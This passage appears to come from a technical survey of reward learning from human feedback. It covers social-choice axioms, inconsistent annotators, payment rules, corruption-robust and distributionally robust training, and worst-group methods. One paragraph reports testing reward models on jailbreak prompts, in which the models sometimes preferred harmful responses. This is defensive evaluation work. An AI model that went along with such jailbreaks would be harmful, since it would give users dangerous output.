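They also find that the problem disappears if hidden context shifts each response's benefit by an independent random amount drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. The pooled fit then ranks responses by average benefit. This condition may describe careless misjudgements, but not two groups that consistently want different things.

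### Losing a unanimous preference

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two axioms from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the reward model to produce the ranking that matches the majority's choice on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. Their reward model is linear, so a response's score is a weighted sum of its features.

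They prove that Bradley-Terry training of a linear model can violate both axioms, even if every annotator ranks every response. The same is true of almost any convex training loss, and the usual losses are convex. A small example, adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), shows how. Two thirds of annotators care only about accuracy, one third care only about clarity, and all of them choose without error.

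| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Fitted score, relative to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 0.47 |
| R | 3 | 0 | 0.94 |

The majority prefers R to Q and Q to P, so the fitted scores rise from P to Q to R. But accuracy and clarity add up to 5 for P, 4 for Q and 3 for R, and the only weights that produce these scores are −0.47 for both features. The reward model has learned to penalize accuracy and clarity, although each annotator values one of them and none dislikes the other. It would score a response with 4 for accuracy and 6 for clarity below all three, although every annotator would prefer that response.

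Adding a unanimous comparison doesn't necessarily fix this. If a fourth response is 0.01 better than P on both features, everybody picks it over P, but the refitted model still scores it lower. The two responses are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the loss, while the disputed comparisons involve large differences and largely determine the fit.

Without the linear restriction, Bradley-Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality when annotators compare every pair equally often. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the violation can persist with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with a neural network that has one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. They also show that a linear model satisfies Pareto optimality, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared responses point evenly in all directions and have equal lengths. Majority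 consistency can still fail. Their "voters" are written principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and unanimity is more likely among three principles than among thousands of people.

Ge and colleagues instead change the rule. Training on the majority's choice for each pair satisfies majority consistency, but they prove that no linear rule using only those choices can always respect unanimity. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it takes the response that beats the most others in majority votes, among those a linear model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This satisfies both axioms, but the designer must know or estimate the majority's choice for every pair.

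*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) adds a separate correction to each response's linear score and looks for the smallest corrections that satisfy the axioms. The corrections don't carry over to new responses, so a second method also makes the linear part as accurate as possible. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, that linear part violated the axioms 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

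With any of these repairs, the reward model can still change when the annotator pool changes. If the share of annotators who care only about accuracy falls from two thirds to one third, every majority choice in the example reverses, and a rule that satisfies majority consistency has to reverse its ranking too.

### When there is no preference to report

The problem so far has been how to combine annotators' preferences, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't record a preference at all. They used a language model to search two existing datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had judged. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

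Inconsistent pairs made up 20% of the total in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which both the prompt and the response were repeated exactly. They classified 25 as *non-attitudes*, where the annotator had no view but had to give a rating. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. In four others, the annotator seemed to have misread the task, and the last case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

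These inconsistencies don't average out across annotators. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The result shows how much the verdicts depend on whose labels the designer keeps, but not that filtering makes them better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs also differed in meaning, so some of the gaps between ratings may reflect real judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is not yet known whether filtering improves a reward model. Both datasets used ratings, and choices between two responses may be more stable. The researchers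 report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so inattention alone is unlikely to explain them.

Payment rules reward annotators for reporting a signal, but here they may have none to report. Suppose Ana and Ben have no view on a comparison, but each leans towards the better-formatted response and chooses it 80% of the time. If each response is equally likely to be the better-formatted one, they match on 68% of such comparisons and on 50% of unrelated ones. At a dollar a match, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays each of them the difference, 18 cents on average, which is the same as it pays careful readers in the 50/50 pool. Ana and Ben aren't cheating, and may sincerely believe they are reporting a preference.

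The designer could pay annotators five cents for answering "no view". Someone who would otherwise guess at random then earns more by admitting it. A careful reader in the 50/50 pool still earns more by reading, which nets 15 cents after three cents of effort. But in the 0.9 pool, reading nets only 3.5 cents, so everyone would claim to have no view. Ana and Ben wouldn't switch to "no view" for five cents, because their habit earns them 18.

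### Training on labels that may be wrong or out of date

A designer can also accept that some labels will be bad and train in a way that limits the damage. This is easiest when labels flip at random with a known probability, because the designer can correct the observed shares with arithmetic. *SquareχPO* (2025) contrasts this with *Huber corruption*, in which some fraction of the labels can come from any source. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and the learner knows only an upper limit on the total number of flips.

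More data can't remove this kind of damage. In the 70/30 pool, 54.8% of labels favour concise responses, so an adversary who flips 5% of the labels can reverse the result however many labels there are. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) bounds how much better a fitted reward can appear to fit the data than the true reward does. The bound shrinks as comparisons are added, but only down to a term proportional to the fraction of the data that is corrupted.

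A change of pool is harder to cover than a burst of bad labels. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows several sources of feedback, as long as the total deviation of their averaged labels from the true probabilities stays below a fixed limit. Changing from a 70/30 to a 50/50 pool moves the probability by 12 percentage points on every comparison like the one in the example, so the total deviation grows for as long as the new pool keeps labeling.

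*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) allows for a lasting change. Its reward model r minimizes

max over D with d(D, D₀) ≤ ρ of E_D[−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))].

Here D₀ is the distribution of the training data, D is any distribution within distance ρ of it, x is a prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, and σ is the logistic function. The bracketed expression is the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty. In each step, the algorithm reweights the current batch of comparisons to make the average penalty as high as possible within the allowed distance, then updates the reward model to reduce that weighted penalty.

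If the designer finds the exact minimum, V, of the maximum average penalty, and the training data represent D₀ accurately, then the reward model's average penalty will be at most V under *every* distribution within distance ρ, and no other reward model of the same kind will have a lower worst case. Finite data and approximate training add some error.

In the 70/30 example, if the distance is total variation and ρ is 0.13, which is enough to cover the change to a 50/50 pool, the share of labels for concise could be anywhere from 42% to 68%. The best robust difference is then zero, which favours neither response and has a penalty of 0.693 whatever the share. The ordinary fit of +0.19 has a penalty of 0.689 in the old pool and 0.712 in the new one. Where annotators agree more, the robust reward model keeps a difference, but a smaller one than the ordinary fit. If 73% of labels favour one response,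 the robust difference is about 0.41 instead of 1.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea only to the preference probabilities, arguing that more data is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about what people prefer. *TPO* (2026) allows for simultaneous changes in the labels, the prompts and the weights of groups.

These guarantees concern prediction error and take the labels as given. Unlike the margins for changed beliefs in Han and colleagues' payment rule, robust training doesn't ensure that honesty still pays. Suppose 66% of labels favour concise responses and the designer allows for a shift of 12 points, so the fitted difference is +0.16. If annotators who prefer detailed responses flip another 5% of the labels, the share drops to 61% and the difference to zero. Their lie has removed the model's preference for concise responses, yet the penalty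 remains within its guaranteed limit.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Designers who know each annotator's group can train for the group that the model serves worst. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one such method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which calculates a loss for each group and trains against the worst possible weighting of those losses.

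This rule gives a difference of zero for the concise and detailed groups in both the 70/30 pool and the 50/50 pool, because any other value would raise one group's loss above 0.693. Changes in the groups' sizes therefore don't affect it, but it is very sensitive to carelessness. If 70% of annotators prefer concise responses by +1 and the other 30% form a group that clicks at random, pooled training still gives a difference of +0.67, while the worst-group rule gives zero. This is because the random group's loss is lowest at zero and is the higher of the two at any positive difference. A designer who uses such a rule therefore has even more need of payments that get annotators to read the responses.

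Other worst-group rules look at how satisfied each group is with the model, and these can reward exaggeration, as Kleine Buening and colleagues proved for MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose the designer measures a group's dissatisfaction by how far it falls short of always getting its preferred style, and chooses the share of concise responses that makes the larger shortfall as small as possible. The group that prefers concise responses by +1 can report its true preference or claim a difference of +4:

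| Difference it reports | Share of concise responses | Its true shortfall | The other group's true shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| +4 | 67% | 0.33 | 1.33 |

To make the claim, its members only have to choose the concise response 98% of the time instead of 73%. They then seem twice as hard to satisfy as the other group, so the designer favors them. The other group can restore the original share by claiming −8 instead of −2. After a few rounds, the labels would show which style each group prefers but not how strongly. The rule ignores group size, so a handful of accounts that the designer treats as a separate group would have as much influence as everyone else combined.

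### Separate scores and a chosen population

Training a separate reward model for each group avoids some of these problems. In the example, one model learns +1 and the other −2, and neither score changes when the groups' sizes change. But each model has fewer labels to learn from, and the designer must still decide which score to use for a given user, or how to combine the scores in a model that serves everybody.

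If nobody recorded the groups, the designer can still look for signs of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but did not give the model the standard used for each comparison. The features available to the model accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when they trained it on each part alone, but only 53% when they trained it on the combined data, a sign that the data mixed two standards.

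They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A version that judged each response by the low end of its range of scores did so 13% of the time, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This caution suits safety, but it would also penalize any response that divides people for harmless reasons.

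When the designer does know the groups, reweighting can undo a change in the pool. Suppose the model should represent a population that is 70% in favour of concise responses, but the annotators are now split evenly. Counting each label from annotators who favour concise responses 1.4 times, and each label from the others 0.6 times, restores the fitted difference of +0.19. Reweighting reduces precision a little, so that 10,000 reweighted labels are about as informative as 8,600 ordinary ones. It cannot help if one of the groups has left the pool altogether.

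The designer has to choose the target population, because the labels don't determine it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest starting from everyone the system will affect, then selecting annotators by the methods used for citizens' assemblies or stratified surveys. They also give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three standard voting rules produce three different rankings, so even with a perfectly representative pool, the designer still has to choose how to combine the answers.

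Reweighting gives annotators a reason to lie about which group they belong to if the designer relies on them to report it. An annotator who prefers detailed responses can claim to belong to the other group, and each of their labels then counts 1.4 times instead of 0.6 times. The designer would need to assign groups using records that annotators can't change, such as records of where they live, but these may predict taste only weakly.
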